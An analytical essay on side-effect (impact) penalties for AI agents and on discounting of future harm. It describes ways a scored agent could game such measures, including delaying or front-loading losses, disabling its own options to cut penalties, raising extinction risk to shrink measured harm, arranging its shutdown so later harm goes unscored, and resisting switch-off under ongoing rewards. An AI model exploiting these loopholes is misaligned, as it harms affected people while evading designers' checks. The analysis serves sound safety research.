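Turner and colleagues illustrate the need for a rollout with an off-switch. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step. Disabling the switch at step 1 gives a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). If the agent does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so they put the value of doing nothing at γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 these values are 100 and 99, and the penalty is 1. (The one-step penalty should arguably be 0, since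 the agent is on during step 1 whichever action it takes.) If the agent did nothing at both steps, it would be shut down and the goal would be worth 0, so the full effect of disabling the switch is 100. The penalty is too small because the value of doing nothing is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. A rollout removes that assumption by keeping the agent passive until after the shutdown.

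The length of the rollout now acts as an evaluation horizon, because Turner and colleagues compare the two copies at a single step. If they compare them at step 9 and a slower belt breaks the vase at step 12, both copies still contain an intact vase within the agent's reach at step 9, so the penalty doesn't count the breakage.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the copies at every later step instead of on a single date, and give the comparison k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If the vase breaks after k steps and reachability is lower by D from then on, the weights from step k onward add up to γ^k, so the penalty is Dγ^k. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 97% of D if the vase breaks after 3 steps, 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. An agent can therefore still reduce its penalty by choosing a slower belt, even though the comparison has no cutoff date.

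A longer rollout creates problems of its own. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the window has to be long enough to contain an action's delayed effects, but that almost any action has vastly diverging effects in the long run. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They repeat an argument by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong about an AI whose actions shift the Earth's balance very slightly and, within a billion years, alter the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by mass displaced, this would count as a far larger impact than killing everyone alive.

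Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that in a chaotic environment, the penalty for ordinary actions is so large that the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty weight β until the agent acts, real damage may get through as well, because the penalty can't distinguish it from the noise. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures. They knew of no penalty that already did this.

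### Tests in small grid worlds

The early experiments used gridworlds, simulated floor plans of a few squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues tested five. The agent usually earned 1 for reaching a goal. If it caused a specified side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance, a deduction the agent did not observe. It also had 30 random auxiliary goals, none of which mentioned the side effect. Three of the grids involve timing. In the first, the agent faces the off-switch with its two-step delay, and should leave the switch alone and be shut down. In the second, the agent can rescue the vase on its way to destruction and then put it back. In the third, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

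| Agent | Off-switch (delayed effect) | Vase (offsetting) | Pallet (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline, one-step comparison | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Initial inaction baseline with rollouts | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state as baseline | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first two rows are the best evidence that rollouts catch delayed effects. But the agent with rollouts also planned nine steps ahead with an exact model of its world, while the other learned by trial and error, so rollouts may not explain the whole difference. The one-step agent left the switch alone only when its penalty weight exceeded 1, and at that setting agents also didn't finish their tasks.

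Rollouts ran to step 9 in episodes of at most 20 steps. Turner and colleagues report that rollout length didn't affect the results, provided it allowed the relevant interaction to happen. This condition was easy to meet for a shutdown two steps away, but a designer who doesn't know what delayed effects the agent might cause can't tell whether a rollout is long enough.

The one-step agent's performance also varied with its discount factor. When the factor was low, the auxiliary goals depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so just moving incurred a large penalty. In a grid that tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best. Higher discount factors did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

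Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines with several measures of deviation, averaging over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline led the agent to interfere and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase grid, every penalty with a stepwise baseline did well, but the results for the initial inaction baseline depended on discounting. With γᵣ = 0.99, relative reachability led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. With γᵣ = 1, which means no discounting, it didn't, as long as the measure counted only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

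These results show each design at its best. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest performance on a measure that was hidden from the agent and that designers would not have outside a test. They also used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. They call the grids simplistic, and the three main ones don't test whether an agent avoids setting up a breakage for later, so the evidence on delay comes mainly from the off-switch test.

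Researchers have since applied the method to larger settings, but the studies described here don't test longer delays. Lindner and colleagues cite work from 2020 that scaled attainable utility preservation to more complex environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty for side effects with a reward for helping others. The experiments used six small grids based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a drowning child. In the simplest grid, the penalty raised the average share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a more awkward layout, it raised the share only from 49.9% to 66.6%. A vat breaks as soon as the agent hits it, so these results don't show whether the penalty prevents delayed damage.

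*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by having several overseers score each proposed action against a cautious default. The penalty includes a delayed side effect only if an overseer accounts for it when scoring the action.

### Undoing the good and leaving the bad

Rollouts penalize the agent for causing a delayed effect, but they don't give it a reason to prevent that effect afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) illustrates this with a car. The agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road to its destination. Once it accelerates, the car keeps moving by default. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light, and the car will hit them if the agent does nothing.

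Suppose the pedestrian's death counts as a deviation of 100 and nothing else counts. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, because the simulated agent never brakes. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 100 for accelerating, even if it plans to stop at the light.

| Penalty | Drive through the red light | Stop, then drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 100 | 100 |
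| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | 100 | 200 |
| Initial inaction baseline | 100 | 0 |

At the light, the stepwise baseline already includes the pedestrian's death. Driving on adds no further penalty, but if the measure counts every change, stopping adds another 100 to the penalty because it saves someone who would have died by default. Stopping also takes time. So an agent whose reward was large enough to make it set off has no reason to brake. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never moves and the pedestrian lives, so the agent has a reason to stop.

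The long-run version of the one-step harm equation also penalizes the agent only once, but the ordinary utility still gives it some reason to prevent the loss later. In the car example, the task reward covers only the journey, so once the agent has incurred the penalty, its objective gives it no reason to protect the pedestrian.

Stopping at the light is a kind of offsetting, since it undoes the agent's acceleration. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was the point of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. An agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt should not put it back. The initial inaction baseline rewards both closing the door and putting the vase back, while the stepwise baseline rewards neither. In a version of the door example that Lindner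 and colleagues describe, wind through the open door will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

Vika proposes keeping the initial baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent earns a reward at every step while the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses future rewards by putting the vase back on the belt. Where this isn't possible, the designer can restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, provided that rewards are rare and mark real progress. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, while the agent can undo the effects of its actions since the last reward. This version still needs rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and at the end of the episode, or the penalty would miss effects that haven't happened by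 then.

Lindner and colleagues object to the ongoing reward on three grounds. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage in the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards that accumulate along the way. And an agent rewarded for as long as the task remains done has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify which changes follow from reaching the goal, then forbidding the agent to undo those but letting it undo the rest. They consider the problem open for tasks without a clear goal.

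Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed a different penalty in 2022, which Naiff and Goel review. At each step the agent pays γ times its deviation from the baseline after the step, minus its deviation before it. Opening the door adds to the bill and closing it takes the amount off again, apart from discounting. Over a whole episode with discounted penalties, the intermediate terms cancel and only one remains:

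total penalty = γ^T × d(final state, baseline state at T)

assuming that the agent starts at the baseline. The sum of all the stepwise charges is therefore a discounted snapshot at the end of the episode. It lets the agent make temporary changes, which is what the door requires, but it has a snapshot's blind spots. If d looks only at the present condition of things, a vase still intact on the belt at T is free of charge, and so is any damage that the agent has repaired by then.

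### Plans that need a second step

The car example shows a wider fault in inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows each action as if it were the agent's last. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so the penalty includes a crash that the agent would have avoided. The same fault makes any plan look dangerous if its first step is safe only when the next one follows, as when a surgeon opens a patient's chest to operate.

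One solution is to simulate what the agent would actually do next, for instance by letting it follow its current policy in the rollout. A driver who intends to brake would then receive no penalty for the pedestrian when setting off. But if the agent replans at each step and the baseline also restarts, it could avoid the penalty at the start by planning to brake, then drop that plan at the light, where driving on still carries no penalty. Holding the agent to its plan requires a comparison that covers several steps.

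Naiff and Goel consider such a comparison, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and is penalized for the difference from doing nothing over that period. They note that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline of length τ. The agent can therefore offset its effects within the window again, and effects that appear after the window can still go unpenalized. They still think the compromise may be worthwhile. Reversing a recent change is often right, as with the door, and even a bad reversal may do little damage if it comes soon. Reversing an old change can do severe harm, because others may have made decisions that depend on it.

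Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline even when the simulation is accurate. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A longer rollout makes no difference, since the car stays wrecked in the default future. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues think designers need safe defaults before they can use these penalties for tasks that require continuous control.

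### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong objects, in a comment on Vika's post, that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it prefers one course of action now but knows it will prefer another later, so it may accept a loss to restrict its own future choices. In his example, a robot moves on a grid with two buttons and earns a reward the first time it stands on the blue one. The penalty's only auxiliary goal is to stand on the red button. A step that changes the robot's distance from the red button from n to m incurs a penalty of p|γ^n − γ^m|, where p is the value of the red button.

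The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A 46-step detour avoids going near the red button but at one point takes the robot 30 squares away. The robot can also disable its ability to move south for more than 30 turns. After that, walking closer doesn't let it reach the red button any sooner, so it incurs one penalty for the restriction and then takes the direct route without further penalty.

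The totals below use invented values of 100 for the blue button and 20 for the red one, with a restriction that lasts 31 turns. They discount the reward but not the penalties.

| Plan | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 4.7 | 90.7 |
| Detour | −8.3 | 55.3 |
| Disable southward movement, then direct route | 12.6 | 87.8 |

At γ = 0.8 the robot does best by restricting itself. It gives up the option of going south, which it had no use for, because the penalty compares its actions with what it could have done otherwise. At γ = 0.99 this restriction adds more penalty than it avoids. For an agent that discounts future reward so little, giving up the red button for 34 turns greatly reduces attainable reward, while walking a few squares towards it and back changes very little. Whether the robot gains by restricting itself in this grid therefore depends on the discount factor.

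Changing the baseline doesn't remove the problem. Under the initial inaction baseline, the counterfactual robot stays seven squares from the red button, and the real robot can reduce its penalty by making sure it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

One reply is that the inconsistency arises because the model omits the restriction. If the state includes a record of which moves the robot has disabled, the penalty depends only on the current state and action, and an agent with such a reward is normally consistent over time. This answers the formal objection, but the robot at γ = 0.8 still scores higher by disabling itself, even though it takes the same path to the same button and affects the rest of the grid no less.

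## Discounting later harm

A fixed horizon gives full weight to every year up to T and none to any year after it. Exponential discounting, which gives an outcome in year t the weight γ^t, replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual one. The weights that Krakovna and colleagues give to later rollout steps, and their discounted reachability, follow this rule. The total weight of all years together is the effective horizon:

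effective horizon = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 years, so a harm of 1 a year forever counts as much as an undiscounted harm of 1 a year for 20 years. Harm after the effective horizon still counts, since the years from year 20 onward hold 36% of the total weight. A loss in year 100 counts for 0.6% of its size.

Discounting changes what an agent gains by delaying a loss. Suppose a loss of 60 is due in year 5. With a cut-off at T = 5, delaying it by one year removes the whole 60 from the score, while a delay from year 6 to year 7 changes nothing. At γ = 0.95 with no cut-off, moving the loss from year 5 to year 6 lowers its measured size from 46.4 to 44.1, and each further year of delay takes off another 5%. The agent therefore has a small reason to delay every loss. It has no reason to give up much to get a loss past one particular date, so evaluators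 would not find a surplus of losses just after that date.

Front-loading works in the same gradual way. If the agent moves a payment of 60 from year 8 to year 0, the payment's measured value rises from 39.8 to 60.

### The break-even delay

Without discounting, the 15-and-60 plan has a net loss of 45 for any delay n. With a discount factor γ, its total is 15 − 60γⁿ, which takes the following values at γ = 0.95.

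| Delay n, in years | Undiscounted total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −45 | −29.1 |
| 20 | −45 | −6.5 |
| 27 | −45 | −0.02 |
| 28 | −45 | +0.7 |
| 50 | −45 | +10.4 |

The total turns positive once γⁿ falls below 15/60, which happens at 28 years. For any gain G now and larger loss L later, the break-even delay is

n = ln(L/G) / ln(1/γ)

The delay needed for a gain to outweigh a later loss grows with the logarithm of the loss, so a much larger loss requires only a somewhat longer delay. At γ = 0.95, making the loss ten times larger adds about 45 years. An immediate gain of 15 outweighs a loss of 600 that occurs after 72 years, or a loss of 6,000 that occurs after 117.

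Whether harm aversion helps depends on how the designer measures harm. If harm is the discounted running total, it is 0 from year 28 onward, so multiplying it by λ has no effect. If harm is the discounted shortfall sum, λ = 10 makes the loss count eleven times, and the break-even delay rises from 28 years to 74.

### Losses that grow while they wait

Many losses get worse with delay, as a leaking roof does. Suppose the loss grows at a rate g each year. After n years it is 60(1 + g)ⁿ, and its discounted size is 60[γ(1 + g)]ⁿ. One more year of delay therefore multiplies the measured loss by γ(1 + g), and delay lowers it whenever

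γ(1 + g) < 1

At 3% growth and γ = 0.95, the product of the growth factor and γ is 0.9785. Delay still lowers the measured loss, but more slowly, so the break-even delay rises to 64 years. By then the actual loss has grown to about 398, but after discounting it is outweighed by a gain of 15 at the start. Above about 5.3% growth, the product exceeds 1 and delay increases the measured loss.

Economists usually state a discount rate, r, where γ = 1/(1 + r), so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%. An agent can improve its score by postponing any harm that grows more slowly than this rate, however bad the harm is for the people who suffer it. For example, it gains by postponing a leak from a store of waste that will be just as poisonous in fifty years, but not by postponing repayment of a loan at 20% interest.

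Growth is rarely so steady. If a loss grows by half in the first year and then stops growing, delaying it by one year raises its measured size, but delaying it by eight years or more lowers it. An agent scored this way would either accept the loss on time or delay it for many years.

### Approving one more year

Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome t years away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. The weight falls quickly at first and then slowly. With k = 0.2, it falls by 17% in the first year but by only 6% from year 10 to year 11. Psychologists use curves of this shape to describe how people often choose. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the health economist Matthew Taylor mentions people who put off going to the dentist even though they know waiting might make things worse.

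Suppose an evaluator with k = 0.2 can let a loss of 60 happen now or allow a delay, during which the loss grows by 18% a year.

| Delay allowed in year 0 | Loss when it falls | Measured loss in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 1 year | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| 2 years | 83.5 | 59.7 |
| 3 years | 98.6 | 61.6 |
| 10 years | 314 | 105 |

The evaluator approves a one-year delay, intending the loss to occur in year 1. But in year 1 the evaluator faces the same choice with every figure 18% larger, and so approves another year. After ten such approvals, the loss has grown from 60 to 314. The evaluator would have refused a ten-year delay if it had been proposed in year 0, and in year 10 has good reason to regret not accepting the original loss of 60.

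Exponential discounting prevents this reversal, because a year's delay has the same proportional effect however far off it is, but it doesn't prevent the loss. With γ = 5/6, which discounts harm by the same 17% every year, γ(1 + g) is 0.983, so the evaluator would approve the whole ten-year delay at the start and not reverse that decision later.

### Reasons to give later harm less weight

Governments discount for several reasons at once, and a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey separates them. The version that HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has used in the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public projects, is

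r = δ + μ × (growth in consumption) + L

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, a discount for lateness alone. The elasticity μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, and L is an allowance for risk. With δ = 0.5%, μ = 1, growth of 2% and L = 1%, the discount rate is 3.5%.

The growth term reflects the expectation that later people will be richer, so losing £100 will hurt them less. That is a good reason to discount money, but not harm measured in utility, which should already account for how much the loss hurts. British guidance accepted this reasoning for health and used a rate of 1.5%, which leaves out the 2% for growing wealth.

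The argument also reverses when people become poorer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends a rate of 1.5% instead of the standard 3% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits come mostly when society is badly off. A loss in such a period should be discounted less for the same reason.

Another argument for discounting appeals to opportunity cost, meaning what the same resources could earn elsewhere. At a return of 2%, 138 invested today grows to 1,000 in a century, so someone could set aside 138 now to compensate the victim of a loss of 1,000 then. But this helps the victim only if someone invests the money and pays it out, and if money can make up for the loss. If these conditions hold, the victim's utility for that year already includes the benefit of the payment, so no discount is needed. Otherwise,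 discounting credits the agent with compensation that the victim never receives.

Discounting can also make endless sums finite. Without it, a plan that does harm of 1 each year for ever and a plan that does harm of 2 each year both have infinite totals, which can't be used to rank them. At γ = 0.95 the totals are 20 and 40. The drawback, which a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky makes precise, is that sufficiently distant outcomes can't change the ranking. A constant harm has a finite sum at every γ below 1, including 0.999999, so the need for a finite sum is no reason to choose 0.95 in particular. If the harm grows by 6% a year, the sum is infinite even at γ = 0.95.

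Uncertainty about whether the future will arrive is a better reason to discount, because it requires no preference for the present. If there is a 5% chance each year that the world will end, a loss of 60 due in 28 years has a 24% chance of happening, so its expected size is 60 × 0.95²⁸. But plausible risks of extinction justify very little discounting. The *Stern Review* (2006), a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed 0.1% a year. At that rate the 15-and-60 plan breaks even only after 1,386 years.

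Parfit similarly argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that although predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, a less likely harm should count for less because it is less likely, not because it is later. Some distant harms, such as those from long-lived radioactive waste, may be close to certain.

### Pure time preference

Only δ gives a later harm less weight just because it is later. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Even a small δ has large effects over long periods. At 0.5% a year, one death now counts as much as 12 deaths 500 years from now. At 5.3% a year, which corresponds to γ = 0.95, one death now counts as much as 169 deaths a century from now.

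Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If the person had buried the glass safely, the child would not have been hurt. It is hard to see why this wound should matter less than the same wound next week, even though the child had not been born when the glass was left. John Broome, in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), accepts that there can be good reasons to discount future goods, but argues that people's well-being should count equally whenever they live.

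One defence of pure time preference is that people may care more about themselves and their children than about distant strangers. Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), argues that giving every generation equal weight would require the present one to save an unreasonably large share of its income for the many generations after it, and that morality doesn't demand that much.

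These arguments concern how much people must give up for others, and they are weaker when the question is whether people may injure others. Parfit allows that a government may give priority to its own citizens' welfare, but not that it may discount foreigners' deaths when deciding where to test nuclear weapons. Arrow's worry remains, though, because an agent that avoids harm often has to withhold a benefit from someone alive today. With no discounting and no end date, a tiny harm every year forever would outweigh any such benefit.

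Another defence is that a public measure should follow the public's preferences. According to Freeman and Groom, good estimates of those preferences are scarce. They regard rates of both 0 and 0.5% as plausible and recommend keeping 0.5%, while the research centre CETEx recommends 0 because it considers favouring present generations hard to justify morally. Not all individual choices show impatience, either. Hayden Holmes, in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, says that many people would accept slightly worse health today in return for better health later in life. Even people who discount later harm to themselves have no obvious right to discount later harm to the child in the wood.

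The case for δ = 0 is therefore stronger for a measure of harm than for a savings plan. An evaluator who keeps a positive δ can at least report the undiscounted benefits and costs over time. Freeman and Groom recommend this for projects affecting several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. For the 15-and-60 plan, such a report would show a gain of 15 in year 0 and a loss of 60 in year 28, instead of a discounted total of +0.7.

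### A risk of extinction that the agent can change

A defender of discounting can drop δ and keep only the allowance for extinction. The rate then reflects the chance that no one will be there to suffer the loss. This works if the agent can't affect that chance, but an agent that can may be able to lower its measured harm by making extinction more likely.

Suppose a community has a utility of 20 in every year it exists and 0 after extinction. It faces a 1% risk of extinction each year. An agent's act will reduce the community's utility by 60 in year 20, and the agent can also take a gamble that raises the yearly risk of extinction to 5%.

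| How the evaluator handles the risk | Harm without the gamble | Harm with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One discount rate, updated to the actual risk | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| One discount rate, fixed at 1% | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Separate survival chances with and without the act | 49.1 | 1,621.5 |

With an updated rate, the gamble cuts the measured harm by more than half, because the community is less likely to survive until year 20. The rate gives less weight to later years in both streams, so the years lost to extinction never appear as a shortfall. Fixing the rate in advance removes the reward for gambling, but the measure still doesn't include the extra risk as harm.

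The last method treats survival as an outcome of the act. Under the baseline, the community's expected utility is 20 a year for an expected 100 years, or 2,000. With the gamble it is 20 a year for an expected 20 years, less the 21.5, or 378.5. The difference is 1,621.5. (This treats the community as a single victim. A measure that counts only people alive today would miss most of that loss.)

So the reply works only if the evaluator estimates survival separately for each course of events, which leaves no discount rate. Someone other than the agent also has to make these estimates, because the agent could otherwise lower its score by predicting an early end.

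The risk that the agent will be shut down is an even weaker reason to discount later harm. Engineers sometimes interpret γ as the chance that an agent will still be running after another step, which amounts to a random end date. But a person who loses 60 in year 6 loses it whether or not the agent is still running. If the agent's score counted harm only while the agent was running, the agent could choose its own evaluation horizon by arranging to be switched off in year 5, and the loss in year 6 would get no weight.

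According to Freeman and Groom, the existing 1% for L in British practice combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. If the whole 1% stood for extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. They recommend keeping the 1% as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, and handling the other risks elsewhere. They also warn that the largest projects may change the economy's growth rate, which is part of the discount rate, and recommend a full welfare analysis for such projects instead of a standard rate.

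### Official rates and a harm a century away

The University of York (2026) reported in November that the British government had cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Under the older schedule, the rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% up to year 125.

American rates have moved the other way. In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a basic rate of 2%. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) derives it from the after-inflation yield on ten-year government bonds between 1993 and 2022, which was 1.7%, plus 0.3 points to match a different price index. Executive Order 14192 then revoked the 2023 guidance on regulations and reinstated the 2003 version, as the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have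 Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies are to show results at both 3% and 7%.

Other American programmes have their own rates. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* set a rate of 3.25% for federal water projects in the year to September 2026. The consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) told applicants for federal disaster-resilience grants that the rate for their projects was back at 7%, and that the projects would therefore need to show "stronger, more immediate benefits". This is advice to front-load benefits, though an applicant could follow it honestly by choosing a different project.

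The table shows how much a harm of 1,000 in year 100 counts today under each rate.

| Rate | Use | Present size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US regulations under the 2023 guidance | 138 |
| 3% | US regulations, lower rate | 52 |
| 3.25% | US water projects, year to September 2026 | 41 |
| 7% | US regulations, higher rate, and disaster-resilience grants | 1 |
| 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | UK, older schedule | 51 |
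| 3%, falling to 2.25% | UK, recommended standard schedule | 78 |
| 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | UK, recommended for protection against disasters | 339 |

At 7%, a harm in a century would have to be about 868,000 to count as much as a harm of 1,000 today. The rate also determines which harms an agency can delay to improve its figures. At 2%, these are harms that grow by less than 2% a year. At 7%, they include a harm that grows by 6% a year, which becomes about 340 times larger over the century. These rates are for effects valued in money, so applying them to utility would discount for growing wealth twice.

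A schedule of discount rates that fall with distance in time can reproduce the hyperbolic reversal. Suppose a loss due in year 40 would grow by 2.7% if it were delayed to year 41. An evaluator using the recommended British schedule today would refuse the delay, because the rate for those years is 2.5%. An evaluator who applied the same schedule afresh in year 30 would use 3% and approve it. Freeman and Groom justify falling rates by uncertainty about long-run growth. An evaluator who has learned more about growth by year 30 may therefore have good grounds for a different answer, but restarting the schedule is not in itself a good reason to change the answer.

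Britain has also combined discounting with a cut-off. Since 2018, according to HM Treasury, its calculations have stopped at 125 years. Under the older schedule, a harm of 1,000 counted as 27 if it occurred in year 125 and as nothing if it occurred a year later. Freeman and Groom recommend analysing welfare directly beyond that point, because small errors in the discount rate compound into very large differences over such long periods.

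## Comparing futures that have no end date

Removing T is the obvious way to stop an agent from moving losses past it. This is easy for one person, because the comparison can end when the person dies. It is harder for a community, which can go on gaining or losing for longer than anyone can foresee. Suppose the 15-and-60 plan gives a community 15 in year 0 and takes away 60 in year n, against a baseline of 0 every year. The example treats the community as a single subject to set aside the non-identity problem.

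### Adding up every year

The simplest open-ended rule keeps a running total with no final year. Let D(N) be the total up to year N, before the "max" is applied. The harm is the number that D(N) settles at as N grows, or 0 if that number is negative. For the plan, D is −15 until year n − 1 and 45 after that, so the harm is 45 for every n, and the agent gains nothing by delaying the loss.

The weakness of this rule is that D may never settle on a single value. Suppose that after year n the agent gives the community 1 in one year, takes it back the next, and repeats this forever. D then alternates between 44 and 45, so the infinite sum is undefined, even though the community is always at least 44 behind. If the scoring program treats an undefined sum as no harm, this small fluctuation removes the whole penalty.

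The overtaking criterion deals with small fluctuations by comparing running totals. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) gives a version in which one stream is better than another if, from some year on, its running total stays ahead by more than some fixed positive amount. The baseline's total moves ahead in year n and stays ahead, so the plan is harmful by this criterion with or without the fluctuation of 1.

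This rule also fails when the fluctuation is larger. If the agent gives and takes back 50 instead of 1, D alternates between 45 and −5. The baseline and the plan keep overtaking each other, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Chichilnisky (1996) raises this objection in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*. Counting every unranked plan as harmful would catch this one, but it would also include the reverse plan, which leaves the community alternately 45 ahead and 5 behind.

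### Averages and patience

The long-run average is the limit of D(N) divided by the number of years so far. For the plan, this ratio is 45/(N + 1), which shrinks to 0, so the rule counts the plan, or even a thousand such plans, as doing no harm. An agent can even cause losses forever without the rule counting them as harm, if it spaces them further and further apart. With a loss of 60 in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total grows without limit, but the average loss per year falls to 0.64 by year 1,024 and about 0.001 by year 1,048,576. The rule counts only a shortfall that persists at a steady rate.

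Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, uses discounting without choosing a specific discount factor γ. One stream is better than another if its discounted total is higher at every γ between some threshold and 1. The plan's discounted total is 15 − 60γⁿ, which is negative whenever γ is above 0.25 to the power 1/n.

| Delay n, in years | Harmful at every γ above |
|---|---|
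| 6 | 0.794 |
| 28 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.9986 |

The threshold is below 1 for every n, so the plan is harmful however long the delay. The rule also gives a result for the fluctuation of 50. As γ approaches 1, the discounted total approaches −20, halfway between −45 and 5, so the plan counts as harmful.

However, a program that calculates scores usually needs a specific γ, and the designer has to choose it before seeing the agent's plans. Every fixed γ has a break-even delay. With γ = 0.99, the plan passes at any delay of 138 years or more. Letting γ approach 1 also fails to rank some streams. Suppose the community is 1 ahead in year 0, 1 behind in each of years 1 to 9, 1 ahead in each of years 10 to 99, and so on, switching at each power of ten. The discounted total then keeps changing sign as γ approaches 1.

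Blackwell optimality also retains a slight preference for later losses. Moving a loss of 60 from year 5 to year 6 raises the discounted total at every γ below 1, so an agent scored this way will always accept a delay that has no other effect. It will refuse a delay that adds a fixed loss, however small, because the added loss outweighs the improvement once γ is close enough to 1. The criterion therefore favours the earlier generation when two streams would otherwise tie, so Zame isn't quite right to list it, as the "patient limit", among the rules that treat all generations equally.

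### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky calls a rule a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a year after which nothing that happens could change the ranking. Every discounted sum is such a dictatorship. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, explains that utility in any one year has an upper and a lower limit, and that the total weight of the years after year N shrinks towards zero as N grows. So if two streams have different totals, there is a year after which no change in utility could reverse their ranking.

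The 15-and-60 plan with a delay of 50 years and γ = 0.95 has a discounted total of +10.4. If the community's utility can never differ from the baseline by more than 100 in a year, all the years from year 103 onward can change that total by at most 10.2. The plan could therefore lower the community's utility by another 100 a year forever from year 103 and still count as a benefit. A γ closer to 1 would make that date later but would not remove it.

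Chichilnisky gives the example of valuing today everything the earth will produce 200 years from now. At a discount rate of 5%, she puts that value at a few hundred thousand dollars. This looks far too low, because world output was roughly $30 trillion a year when she wrote, and discounting that over 200 years leaves about $1.7 billion. Her point still holds, since $1.7 billion is very little for a year of world output.

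The long-run average has the opposite fault. She calls it a dictatorship of the future, because no finite number of years can affect it. Her solution is to add the two kinds of rule together:

value = (discounted sum of u) + φ × (long-run level of u)

The designer chooses the weight φ, which is a positive number. With a finite number of generations, the rule would give each generation less weight than the one before and add some extra weight for the last. Chichilnisky proves that rules of this form avoid both dictatorships, and that under certain regularity conditions no other rules do.

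The new term changes nothing for the 15-and-60 plan. The community returns to the baseline after year n, so its long-run level is 0 with or without the plan. At γ = 0.95, the plan still passes once the delay reaches 28 years.

The long-run term matters for losses that never stop. Suppose a plan gains 15 now and loses 1 a year forever, starting in year 100. The discounted loss is only 0.12, but with φ = 20 the long-run term adds a further loss of 20, so the plan is about 5 worse than the baseline. The agent can't avoid the long-run term by postponing the loss, because the long-run level is the same whenever the loss begins. But if the agent arranges for the loss to stop after a million years, the long-run term returns to 0 and the plan comes out 14.9 better than the baseline.

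### What no explicit rule can do

Each of these rules fails somewhere, and mathematicians have shown that the failures are not just a lack of ingenuity. A rule that left an agent no opening would meet three conditions:

1. It ranks any two streams, or declares them equally good.
2. It treats generations equally, so that exchanging the utilities of any two years makes no difference.
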